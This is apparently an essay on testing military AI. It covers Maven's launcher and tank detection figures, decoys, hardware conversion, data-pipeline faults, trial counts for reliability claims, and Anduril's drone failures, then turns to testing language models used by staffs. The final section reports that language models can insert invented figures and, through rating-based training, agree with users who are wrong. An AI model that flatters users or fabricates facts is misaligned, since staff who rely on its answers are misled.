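Launcher crews, unlike the weather, can adapt once they learn that aircraft are searching for them. They can park under trees, hang nets or set out decoys. A laboratory score averages the model's performance over conditions that nobody chose to make it fail, so it overstates how well the model will perform against crews who are trying to defeat it. The worst-case tests that Brown and colleagues recommended give a better idea of how much an adversary could gain.

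Decoys reduce precision most among the alerts in which the detector has the highest confidence. Suppose the 10,000 images contain 100 launchers and 200 good decoys, and the detector reports 90 per cent of each as launchers. Precision across all alerts falls only from 15 to 12 per cent, because false alarms from things like rocks and shadows already outnumber the decoys. But those false alarms may typically get low confidence figures, while a good decoy gets as high a figure as a launcher. If the headquarters sends aircraft only to the most confident alerts, about two in three of those alerts could be decoys.

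Maven's early models in Ukraine couldn't distinguish a destroyed tank from a working one. A model with this flaw will keep reporting wrecks, which then serve as decoys, so the enemy may not need to build any.

The headquarters can also change the mix of targets by destroying the ones it finds. In another invented case, 90 launchers stand in the open and ten under nets. The detector finds 86 of those in the open and four of those under nets, which is 90 per cent overall, and the force destroys all of them. Six of the ten remaining launchers are under nets. If the detector's recall on each group stays the same, it will find about six of the ten next time. Overall recall will have fallen from 90 to about 62 per cent without any crew changing its behaviour. The real fall would probably be larger, because the four launchers the detector missed in the open were probably harder to see than the 86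 it found there.

### Conversion for field hardware

The model that passed in the laboratory probably ran on a large computer. To fit it on an aircraft, engineers may store its numbers less precisely, remove connections that contribute little, or translate it into the format that an onboard chip accepts. Each step changes the model's scores slightly. Most answers stay the same because most scores are well above or below the alert threshold. The answers that change are for images with scores near the threshold, which tend to show small, distant or hazy launchers.

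Suppose the converted detector finds 435 of the 500 test launchers, compared with 450 before. Overall recall has fallen only from 90 to 87 per cent, but if 12 of the 15 additional misses were in dust haze, recall in haze has fallen from 90 to 78 per cent, below the headquarters' pass mark of 80.

Testers can look for such changes without labels by running the original and converted models on the same images and examining every disagreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this differential testing. They cite other researchers who used a tool called CRADLE to run 30 models on three software frameworks and found more than 100 inconsistencies between the frameworks. So the software that runs a model can affect its output even when the model itself is unchanged. Differential testing misses errors that both versions share, so it can confirm that a conversion was faithful but cannot establish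 that the original model was accurate.

Maven's team has also had trouble moving its models onto drones. According to Bateman and Manson, the team took models built to find tanks and similar objects in satellite images and adapted them to run on drones and recognise Chinese ships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly stalled because each type of drone needed its own integration and the models arrived late. The viewpoint, targets and hardware all changed together, so the episode does not show how much conversion alone reduces performance.

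### Faults elsewhere in the data pipeline

Images pass through a lens, a data link and several pieces of software before they reach the model, and a fault in any of these changes the model's input. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on vessels with a single camera, and that a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable. Software faults are harder to notice. If a server halves the width of every image to save bandwidth, launchers in the model's input are half the size they were in its training images, and no error message appears.

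A fault later in the system can also spoil a correct detection. Munsell, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that took over much of Maven, told a symposium that combatant commanders expected locations accurate to within two metres so that they could use precision-guided munitions (Via Satellite, 2023). A detector might find a launcher, but the system could attach coordinates 50 metres away because the camera's clock is out of step with the navigation unit's. The detection would still count as correct in a laboratory test that only checks labels on images.

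Outdated data can cause serious errors in the field. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a strike at Shajareh Tayyebeh, an Iranian school beside a Revolutionary Guard site. According to the essay, the strike was blamed on AI's use of data from before the school opened, and nobody checked recent satellite images. This is an essayist's account, not the finding of an investigation. If the account is right, a more accurate image-recognition model would not have prevented the strike, because the information was out of date.

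Replaying the laboratory images through the fielded system helps distinguish pipeline faults from the effects of a changed scene. If the detector found 450 of 500 launchers in the laboratory but finds only 380 when the same images pass through the aircraft's software, terrain can't explain the loss. Engineers can then locate the fault by feeding the images in at successive points in the chain until the score recovers. A replay can't expose faults that occur before its starting point, such as spray on the lens. Test teams may have to work out much of this themselves, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues found plenty of research on testing models alone but little on testing them after integration.

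### Maven's published figures

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the corps developed the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software platform, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in the corps' evaluations, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, which relays the figures from Bloomberg, describes the task as identifying a tank and adds that Maven's score fell to 30 per cent in snow.

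These reports don't give the number of images, whether the analysts and the model were tested on the same ones, or how many false alarms each raised. They also give no score for the analysts in snow, which would show whether snow makes tanks hard for people to recognise too. They include no matching laboratory score, so the 60 per cent doesn't measure a fall from laboratory to field. The fall from 60 to 30 per cent in snow comes closer to measuring the effect of a changed condition.

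The 24-point gap also does not show whether Maven is worth using. Members of the Maven team told Manson that comparing Maven with people was unfair, because a model can search far more ground than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking. A model could also search more images than the analysts at the invented headquarters, who have time to open only a third of them.

Accounts of Maven's first combat trials differ widely on how well it performed. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after the trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The two figures may describe different places or dates. They could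 also both be true of one model, if the first is close to recall and the second concerns precision. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms has 80 per cent recall, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

Outsiders can't resolve this because the programme's detection performance is classified, as Munsell said in 2023. War on the Rocks calls the 2024 figures the most recent public test data and says that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. Manson's 2026 accounts are newer, but their percentages mostly concern earlier deployments. She reports that accuracy in recent work on Chinese ships remains disappointing despite an enormous collection of images, but she gives no score. NATO acquired its own version of the platform in 2025, so this lack of evidence affects other countries too.

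### Civilian measurements of the drop

Civilian researchers publish their images, labels and models, so their measurements are easier to check. Much of this work began with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in an annual recognition contest. By 2015 a model had an error rate of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, slightly below a human figure of 5.1 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The model's answer counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses.

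In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original collection method as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, even though these showed the same kinds of object and nobody had deliberately changed the terrain or the camera, or tried to fool the models.

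WILDS, published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, collected real-world cases in which the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. In one data set, the task is to recognise from satellite images how a building or piece of land is used. The standard model, trained on images taken before 2013, was right about 53 per cent of the time on images from 2016 onwards, but only about 32 per cent of the time in the worst region. In another data set, a model that detects tumours in tissue slides was about 93 per cent accurate at hospitals that had supplied training data, but about 70 per cent accurate at a new one. Today's models would score differently, but both cases resemble a military model's move to a new theatre.

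### When laboratory rank still helps

The same research gives a reason not to discard laboratory scores. On ImageNetV2 every model scored lower, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with higher original scores tended to lose less. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern across many other shifts. When the researchers plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lay close to a straight line. This held for the satellite and wildlife-camera images in WILDS.

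A force with many candidate models can reasonably use laboratory rank to make a first selection, as long as the differences are larger than sampling error. According to *Point, click, destroy*, more than 1,500 Maven models were narrowed to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and no test team could try that many in the field. But rank can't show whether the top-ranked model is good enough, since the best of 1,500 could still miss half the launchers in snow.

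The pattern does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for the tumour slides and for some artificially corrupted images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that the straight line often results from pooling groups of images that behave differently. They searched the shifted test sets for such groups and found some, occasionally covering more than half of a set, on which models with better laboratory scores did worse. Because they were looking for these reversals, their results show that reversals exist and can be large, but not how often a user would meet one.

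Two models' ranking can reverse in the field when one of them earned its laboratory score from a cue that is unreliable there. For example, a hypothetical detector might recognise launchers partly by their tracks in sand and score 94 per cent over desert, while a rival relies on the vehicle's shape and scores 91. In woodland, where tracks are rare, the rival would probably win. Hardware can also change the order, as with the competitor's detector that ranked second on clean images but held up better under the data link's compression. Laboratory rank is therefore most useful for comparing candidates that learned from similar data and will run on the same equipment. Even then, a ranking pooled across conditions should not decide between them if the headquarters expects mostly snow.

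### Estimating field accuracy without labels

A force that takes the detector to a new area soon has thousands of images, but nobody has yet checked which ones show launchers. Several methods try to estimate the model's performance from such images, but all of them need the system to keep its inputs and outputs, which it won't necessarily do. At a 2022 workshop, one Pentagon tester warned that these records may be unavailable and that adding instruments later might change how the software runs, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

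The simplest method uses the number of alerts to estimate the base rate:

base rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the detector raises 585 alerts on 10,000 images, the alert rate is 5.85 per cent. With the laboratory's recall and false-alarm rate, the formula gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1 per cent, so the staff can expect precision of about 15 per cent. But this estimate is reliable only if the laboratory rates still hold. An area with no launchers and a false-alarm rate of 5.85 per cent would also produce 585 alerts, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

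Other methods predict accuracy in the field from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set a confidence cut-off on labelled test data so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. The detector was right on 92.5 per cent of the test images, so 7.5 per cent of them would fall below the cut-off. If 20 per cent of the field images fall below it, the method predicts 80 per cent accuracy. The method did better than earlier ones in their experiments, but they also showed that no such method can work for every kind of shift without assumptions about how the data have changed.

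The assumption failed in the Air Force experiment. A tester who used the model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy would have predicted about 90 per cent, but the measured accuracy was about 25 per cent. A more refined cut-off would also struggle with a model that stays confident when it is wrong. Rare targets pose another problem because these methods usually predict accuracy. If launchers appear in one image in 100, the detector could go from finding 90 per cent of them to finding none, and its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

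Testers can also compare several models' answers on the same field images. If the models often disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is less reliable evidence that they are right, because models trained on the same desert images may all miss the same launcher in the snow.

A different approach measures how far the field images are from the training images, using either a standard statistical measure or one that experts design for the task. This distance can replace blur or noise in the error-rate plots that Brown and colleagues recommend. Suppose clear desert scores 0, dust haze 1, woodland 2 and snow 4, and the detector's recall is 96, 90, 80 and 60 per cent respectively. Jungle images score 3, so the plot suggests recall of about 70 per cent. That is a guess from four points, and it assumes that the measure captures the differences that affect recall. A count of changed pixels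 might not, because a net can hide the launcher completely while altering far fewer pixels than a change of season that leaves it visible.

Distance from the training data is more dependable for deciding which images to check first. Jane Pinelis, then at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told the 2022 workshop that the office's testers calculated how far a new data point was from everything the model had trained on, which helped them prioritise labelling. The furthest images are good candidates for retraining, but they would give a biased estimate of performance, so testers should estimate it from a separate random sample.

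Precision takes little work to measure this way. If analysts check 100 randomly chosen alerts and 15 are correct, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either side of 15 per cent, or somewhat more if many of the alerts come from the same flight. Recall takes far more work, because the analysts must also search images for which the model produced no alerts. If there is one launcher in every 100 images, they would have to examine about 10,000 random images to find 100 launchers, and the margin on recall would still be about 6 points. The headquarters could avoid most of that work by parking its own launchers, or convincing replicas, in similar terrain and recording where each one stood.

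## Testing the system in operational conditions

If the headquarters parks launchers at recorded positions, the test agency can use them to test the whole system, and the people who work with it, in operational conditions. This can expose faults that a test on a set of images can't, such as a queue of alerts so long that the night shift never reaches the right one. Such a test is also expensive, and a test range might manage only three flights a day, whereas the laboratory test scored 1,000 images. The agency therefore has to plan carefully what to test on each flight.

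### Designing the test

The agency begins with the mission, which in the invented case is to find a launcher in a search area and report its position before it moves. A good result on the wrong mission is of little use. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Inside Anduril* that Brian Schimpf, chief executive of the American weapons company Anduril, conceded that its Altius drone had not matched Ukraine's needs. The company designed Altius for launch from aircraft, because US forces usually fight far from their bases. Ukraine needed something cheap that troops could launch from the ground, so it could have learned little from even perfect results in air launches.

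The test should involve typical users with the usual amount of training, and these include more than the analysts. For the cybersecurity part of an operational test, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists maintainers, network administrators and the help desk among what a representative test may include.

Soldiers playing the enemy, called the opposing force, hide the launchers. If they follow a script, the flights are comparable but the enemy is unrealistically passive. If they can act freely, they will learn from each flight, so the last week of the test will be harder than the first. The agency could count only scripted flights towards the pass mark, then add a few days of free play and report those separately.

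Next, the agency chooses five factors that could change the result, each with two settings: range to the target (near or far), weather (clear or hazy), clutter (open desert or woodland), jamming of the data link (off or on) and the analysts' workload (a short or long queue of images). That makes 32 combinations. A well-chosen half of them, 16, is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, as long as combinations of three or more have little extra effect. Flying each of the 16 three times takes 48 flights. The agency should fly them in random order. If it left all the jammed flights until last, the analysts would have had weeks of practice by then, and jamming would look less harmful than it is. The test range has no snow, so the flights will provide no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

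The American manual on testing AI requires a plan that gives priority to conditions likely to push the system outside its expected limits, but it does not set a number of trials. The Department of Defense also requires the plan to explain when and how often the model is trained, including during the test. For example, if the contractor retrains a detector after the 20th of 48 flights, the agency has tested two models, one on 20 flights and the other on 28.

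The agency then has to define a trial and a failure. Here a trial is one flight over an area that contains one launcher. It succeeds if the cell reports the launcher within 30 minutes of the first image that shows it, and within 50 metres of its true position. Anything else is a failure, whatever the cause. The headquarters asks for success on at least 80 per cent of such missions. The agency also flies over some empty areas, so that the cell can't assume there is always something to find, and counts false reports from those flights separately.

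These definitions matter because many events are ambiguous. At Anduril's test site in Texas, Garfinkle watched an engineer count down to an Altius launch, but nothing happened. The next attempt worked. This could count as one successful trial with a delay or as two trials with one failure, and a tester who decides afterwards can choose whichever makes the system look better. The same applies to cancelled trials. A tester can reasonably discard a flight because the range closed, but not because the aircraft's engine wouldn't start.

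To establish ground truth, the agency puts a satellite tracker on each launcher and logs every net and decoy. It does not show this record to the analysts or the contractor until the test ends. So that it can work out why a mission failed, the agency also synchronises the clocks and saves what each stage of the system produced: the camera's image, the image that reached the model, the model's answer, the analyst's screen and the final report.

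The manual also requires testers to document unexpected outcomes, some of which happen on successful missions. For example, an analyst might find every launcher by ignoring the model's alerts and opening the largest image files. The score sheet would show a success even though the model contributed nothing.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system succeeds on a fraction *R* of its missions. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. By convention, a test supports a claim at 90 per cent confidence if a system that only just fell short of the claim would have at most a 10 per cent chance of passing. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives the number of trials needed when no failures are allowed:

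n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability), rounded up

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, this is ln(0.1) / ln(0.95), or 44.9, so the claim takes 45 trials. If the agency allows failures, it needs more.

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed | Trials with two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
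| 80% | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 5,321 |

Running 2,302 trials at three flights a day would take more than two years, so claims of 99.9 per cent reliability for a whole mission almost never rest on live trials alone.

Even one failure weakens a claim considerably. If a system fails once in 45 trials, the agency can claim about 92 per cent reliability, instead of 95 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. It could still claim 95 per cent reliability, but with only about 67 per cent confidence. The agency has to decide before testing starts how many failures to allow. If it responds to a failure by flying another 32 missions and using the 77-trial row, a system that is exactly 95 per cent reliable has two chances to pass, and would do so about 15 per cent of the time instead of 10.

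A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99 per cent has only a 64 per cent chance of completing 45 trials without a failure. It has an 82 per cent chance of passing a 77-trial test that allows one failure, so the longer test reduces the force's risk of rejecting a system it should have bought.

The formula is useful for reading company announcements. Defense Daily's *Anduril Touts Success Of New Loitering Munition In Live Tests* reports Anduril's statement that its Altius-700M, a drone that carries a warhead into its target, scored direct hits on all six missions in a September 2023 test in Utah. Six successes out of six show only that reliability is at least 68 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. Three of the missions used inert drones, and the three live flights alone lower that minimum to 46 per cent. The true figure may be far higher,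 but six missions are weak evidence for a headline such as C4ISRNET's *Anduril attack drone deemed accurate and effective in Dugway trials* (2024).

In the launcher test, 48 successes out of 48 would support a claim of 95 per cent, but only for the mix of conditions that the agency flew. Half the flights face jamming, and 24 successes out of those 24 would support a claim of 91 per cent. Only 12 flights have both jamming and haze, which would support 83 per cent. A commander who expects jamming every night should use the 91 per cent figure.

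The formula also assumes that trials are independent, so testers can't use video frames to increase the count. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames, but they are clustered, as the laboratory images were. With the same correlation of 0.2 within a flight, the design-effect formula makes them equivalent to at most five independent images (1 / 0.2), however long the video is. For a claim about missions, the whole flight is one trial. Flights can also share a source of error. If one imagery cell handles all 48, the result may reflect that cell as much as the system, so the agency should rotate several cells through the test.

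### Ways to get more evidence

The headquarters couldn't afford enough live flights to support a claim of 99 per cent. It can add evidence from simulation, running the model silently, developmental tests and a limited release, but each leaves something out.

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a system in operational conditions. Live tests use real people and real equipment, virtual tests use real people and simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. The manual calls for combining all three, partly so that testers can safely explore failures and conditions that are rare or dangerous. For example, the agency could show real analysts recorded images while a computer imitates a jammed data link, and run hundreds of such missions in a month.

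The simulation then needs validation against reality. A good way is to use it to predict the results of the live flights in each condition before anyone flies them. If it predicts 90 per cent success in haze and the cell succeeds on only 15 of 24 hazy flights, the simulation is wrong about haze. Agreement is weaker evidence, because 24 successes out of 24 are consistent with a true reliability of either 92 or 99.9 per cent. For the same reason, 2,302 simulated missions without a failure show 99.9 per cent reliability only for the simulated system and environment.

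A simulation also contains only the situations that somebody thought to include. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the performance of opaque AI components is unknown in scenarios nobody has tested. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This would avoid duplicated work and would probably make it harder for a supplier to build a simulation that suits its own product.

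In silent running, the model receives real images from current operations, but nobody sees its alerts. The analysts work as usual, and testers compare the two sets of results later. This tests the model with the actual sensors, terrain and base rate, and its mistakes can't harm an operation. Testers can't learn from it how analysts would respond to the alerts or whether many false alerts would slow them down. They also can't measure the effect on later flights, since an unseen alert can't cause an aircraft to turn back for a second look.

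Ground truth is harder to obtain as well. Suppose that, in the images the analysts open during a month, they find 40 launchers and the model finds 36, including 30 of the same ones. Together they found 46. If the analysts and the model miss launchers independently, the total is about 40 × 36 / 30, or 48, which leaves about two that neither found. But a net that hides a launcher from the model will often hide it from an analyst too, so the number that neither found is probably higher.

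The agency can also combine its own results with those from developmental tests. Under the manual, test organisations should make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) supports this, but points out that contractor, developmental and operational tests have different aims, organisers and degrees of realism, so their results are hard to merge. The agency could give less weight to the less realistic trials. If it counts each developmental trial as half an operational one, 46 developmental and 22 operational successes together count as 45 operational successes.

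The weight of one half is a judgement, and the parties should agree on it before they see the operational results. Weighting also can't make up for conditions missing from the developmental flights. If none of those flights faced jamming, even a thousand of them would provide no evidence about how the system performs under jamming.

The last option is a staged release, in which a few units get the system first and others wait for the results. Months of ordinary use can expose problems with batteries, spare parts and training that a short test would miss. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that US Army units trying out Anduril's Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, found that its power management needed work in extreme cold. The US Air Force has an Experimental Operations Unit for this kind of early use, which tested a prototype of Anduril's Fury,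 an uncrewed jet, in April 2026, according to AIAA's *Air Combat Command Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A CCA Prototype* (2026).

A peacetime release can't show how the system performs against a determined enemy. The first units may also be unusually keen to use it, and they often get more help from the supplier than later ones will. Because these units rely on the system for real work, they need a fallback if its performance becomes a problem. The manual asks test organisations to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

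### Ukraine as a test environment

Combat in Ukraine exposes systems to an enemy who is seriously trying to defeat them, which most tests do not. Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones there early in the war, and they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flights. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first. It redesigned the drone and says it delivered the new version, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023.

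The feedback is also fast. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril says its engineers work alongside Ukrainian units, collect data and install updates. This is a good way to improve a drone, but it makes the drone's performance harder to measure. If the software changes every week, 50 missions may be spread across a dozen versions, none with enough trials to support a claim.

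It is much harder for outsiders to learn how well a weapon worked. The Ukrainian armed forces told Reuters that the effectiveness of weapons is restricted information under state secrecy laws. That leaves companies, officials and unnamed soldiers, who can choose what to disclose. Their accounts of Altius conflict:

- Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.
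- Ukraine's security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence, which announced a contract to send more of them, told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones it had recently received.
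- In May 2026, Anduril told Garfinkle that Ukraine was still using Altius.

These statements could all be partly true. The navy wanted the drones for the Black Sea, while other units may have used them over land, against heavier jamming, or in an earlier version. Outsiders cannot determine whether this explains the differences without a list of launches and results.

Ground truth is also unreliable in combat. A drone that loses its video link sends no picture of what it hit, and an explosion on film may have destroyed a decoy. Crews also have much more reason to publish their successes than their failures. Chomsky reports that Anduril has said electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent early in the war. This admission from a manufacturer is useful, but the figure comes without the number of launches or a definition of a hit, and it does not separate Anduril's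 drones from other companies'.

CNAS mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine, but the public accounts of Altius and Ghost concern crashes, jamming and missed targets. They leave out how often a learned model recognised the right target and whether a person was steering when the drone missed, so they can't show whether AI guidance works in combat.

Armed forces could get better evidence by recording every launch before they know its outcome, noting the intended target, the software version and the jamming conditions. They could then count a drone that vanished as a failure unless someone confirmed a hit. The results would still apply only to Ukraine's missions, so a force planning long flights over the Pacific would have to test those itself.

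### Anduril's failures in US trials

In November 2025, two news organisations published accounts of failures in American trials of Anduril's systems. Reuters had seen an Air Force summary of tests that month at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. In a test of whether an Altius drone could fly and carry out surveillance, an aircraft released the drone and it fell 8,000 feet nose first into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to the ground in a separate test soon afterwards. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

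The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described a US Navy exercise in May 2025 with 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. According to the passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and drifted, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that, unless the software configuration was corrected immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

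Anduril replied that the purpose of testing is to find failures. Its spokesperson told Reuters that these were isolated examples from hundreds of tests in which the company deliberately pushes its systems to their limits. The company also said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, and that such faults should appear in integration exercises like the Navy's. According to Chomsky, Anduril fixed the boats' software before testing resumed.

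This is a good argument about development, because a developer that never sees a failure is probably running easy tests, and it is much better for a boat to stall in a test off California than in a war. It is weaker as evidence that a system is ready for combat, which Anduril had also claimed for Altius. To judge that claim, a buyer needs to know how many comparable trials there were. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. If the two crashes were the only failures in 200 comparable flights, a buyer could be 90 per cent confident that reliability was at least about 97 per cent. With only ten comparable flights, that lower limit would fall to 55 per cent.

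Flight hours alone don't show how reliable or effective a system is. Anduril says one Army brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. If these had been independent and all had succeeded, they would support a reliability of 99.4 per cent, but the company's account doesn't include the number of failures. Anduril also says the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without the drone, but it doesn't define effectiveness in a way that anyone could check.

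One successful flight after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. Anduril describes a separate Altius trial in which engineers found a fault in the launch software, fixed it and flew successfully two days later. Taken alone, that success shows with 90 per cent confidence only that reliability is at least 10 per cent. The engineers no doubt had other evidence that the repair worked, such as reproducing the fault and showing that it had gone, and a buyer should ask to see it.

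Governments sometimes buy systems before they have performed well in trials. DroneXL, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany planned to give three companies contracts worth up to €900 million in total for attack drones, although one company's systems had failed badly in recent military trials. A government can have sound reasons to buy early, such as building up production, but it should then treat the drones as unproven until they pass a test.

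### Separating model faults from other faults

The published causes of the crashes do not justify classifying them as malfunctions of AI systems. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies them that way, and headlines about these events often refer to the failure of AI weapons.

| Event | Published cause | Kind of fault |
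|---|---|---|
| Two Altius crashes at Eglin, November 2025 | None | Unknown |
| Altius launch tube recoiled in a separate trial | Software | Software, with no sign of a learned model |
| Drone boats idled, May 2025 | Software; sailors blamed its configuration | Software or integration |
| Ghost X spun and crashed in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor | Mechanical |
| Damage to the engine of a Fury jet, summer 2025 | A mechanical problem | Mechanical |
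| Early Ghost drones struggled in Ukraine | Terrain and jammed satellite navigation | Navigation and planning |

The engine damage appears to have had an especially mundane cause, since The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* mentions a nail found after a ground run. None of the published causes explicitly involves a learned model, although "software" could include one.

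Drone boats from other companies have had similar trouble. In July 2025, in a US Navy test off California, one stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. Testing each company's software alone might not have revealed these communication problems.

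How engineers fix a fault depends on what kind of fault it is. After a mechanical failure, they can inspect the same part on every aircraft. In ordinary software, they can usually find the faulty instruction or setting, correct it and repeat the test that exposed it. With a learned model, they have to collect more examples like the one it got wrong and retrain it. Retraining may change the model's answers on images it used to get right, so the new version needs a wider set of tests.

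In the hypothetical launcher test, three of the 48 flights failed. On one, the data link froze under jamming. On another, the camera's clock was wrong and the reported position was 80 metres out. On the third, flown in haze, the image reached the model intact but the model raised no alert. The saved records let testers tell these failures apart, and only the third is a fault in the model.

All three still count against the system, because the headquarters would have lost the launcher each time. Three failures in 48 support a reliability of about 87 per cent, which meets the headquarters' requirement of 80 per cent. The contractor may offer to repair the link and the clock and ask the agency to remove those two failures from the total. The agency should keep them in, because nobody has yet flown the repaired system. It can report the causes and the repairs next to the 87 per cent, and repeat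 the flights in the affected conditions.

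## Testing language models that staffs will use

A launcher is either in an image or not, so testers can mark the detector's answers right or wrong. A language model is harder to score because it writes text in response to instructions, called prompts. The invented headquarters wants one to summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about orders and draft plans. Many American staffs already have access to such models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The portal started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon expects staffs to use ChatGPT there for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

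### What changes when the output is text

The detector has one task, but an officer can ask a language model for almost anything, so testers first have to find out what the staff will ask. Most of those requests have many acceptable answers. Two good officers would summarise the same report differently, so testers can't treat either summary as the only correct one. The model's answers to the same request also vary, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

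Errors are also harder to notice. When the detector mistakes a rock for a launcher, an analyst can see the rock in the image. A language model can put an invented fuel figure in a well-written paragraph, and the officer has to open the source document to discover the mistake. O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, traces part of the problem to training in which people rate a model's answers. This rewards the model for sounding confident and for agreeing with users, even when they are wrong. Her paper, *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA), lists the factors that testers of these systems should vary.

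### The gap in the American rules

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI does not apply to generative AI, though the department has promised to update it when test procedures for such models mature. The exclusion appears to be still in force, since the department's index listed the manual without changes in mid-2026. The testing office (DOT&E) also still presented the December 2024 rules on its web page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, in July.

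The general instruction on operational testing covers every system the department obtains through its formal acquisition process, so it should cover a language model bought that way. But testers have no official procedure for applying the instruction to a model that writes text, so they have to assemble one from research and their experience with other systems.

### Choosing the tasks and the scoring rules

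The test agency could start by collecting a month of real requests from the headquarters, sorting them by type and drawing a random sample from each type. Prompts that testers invent are likely to be clearer than those a tired officer writes on a night shift. O'Brien suggests recording each user's experience, subject knowledge, workload and deadline, and including prompts with typing errors, jargon, missing context and several instructions at once. Her example of jargon is "A reg", which is short for "a regulation" but can also mean a law, a policy or a memo.

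The documents need to be realistic as well. Many staff tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model passages to answer from. O'Brien recommends including poor scans, complicated tables, and slides whose meaning depends on layout. She would also add documents that are obsolete, contradict each other or come from a different organisation. When an answer is wrong, testers can paste the correct passage into the prompt and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the search probably failed to find the passage.

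Testers should write the scoring rules before they see any answers. For a summary of an intelligence report, an officer could list the five facts it must contain and the errors that fail it outright, such as a wrong location, time or unit. Otherwise, good prose may lead a grader to overlook a missing fact. The rules must also specify when "I don't know" is the right answer.

### Repeating and varying the prompts

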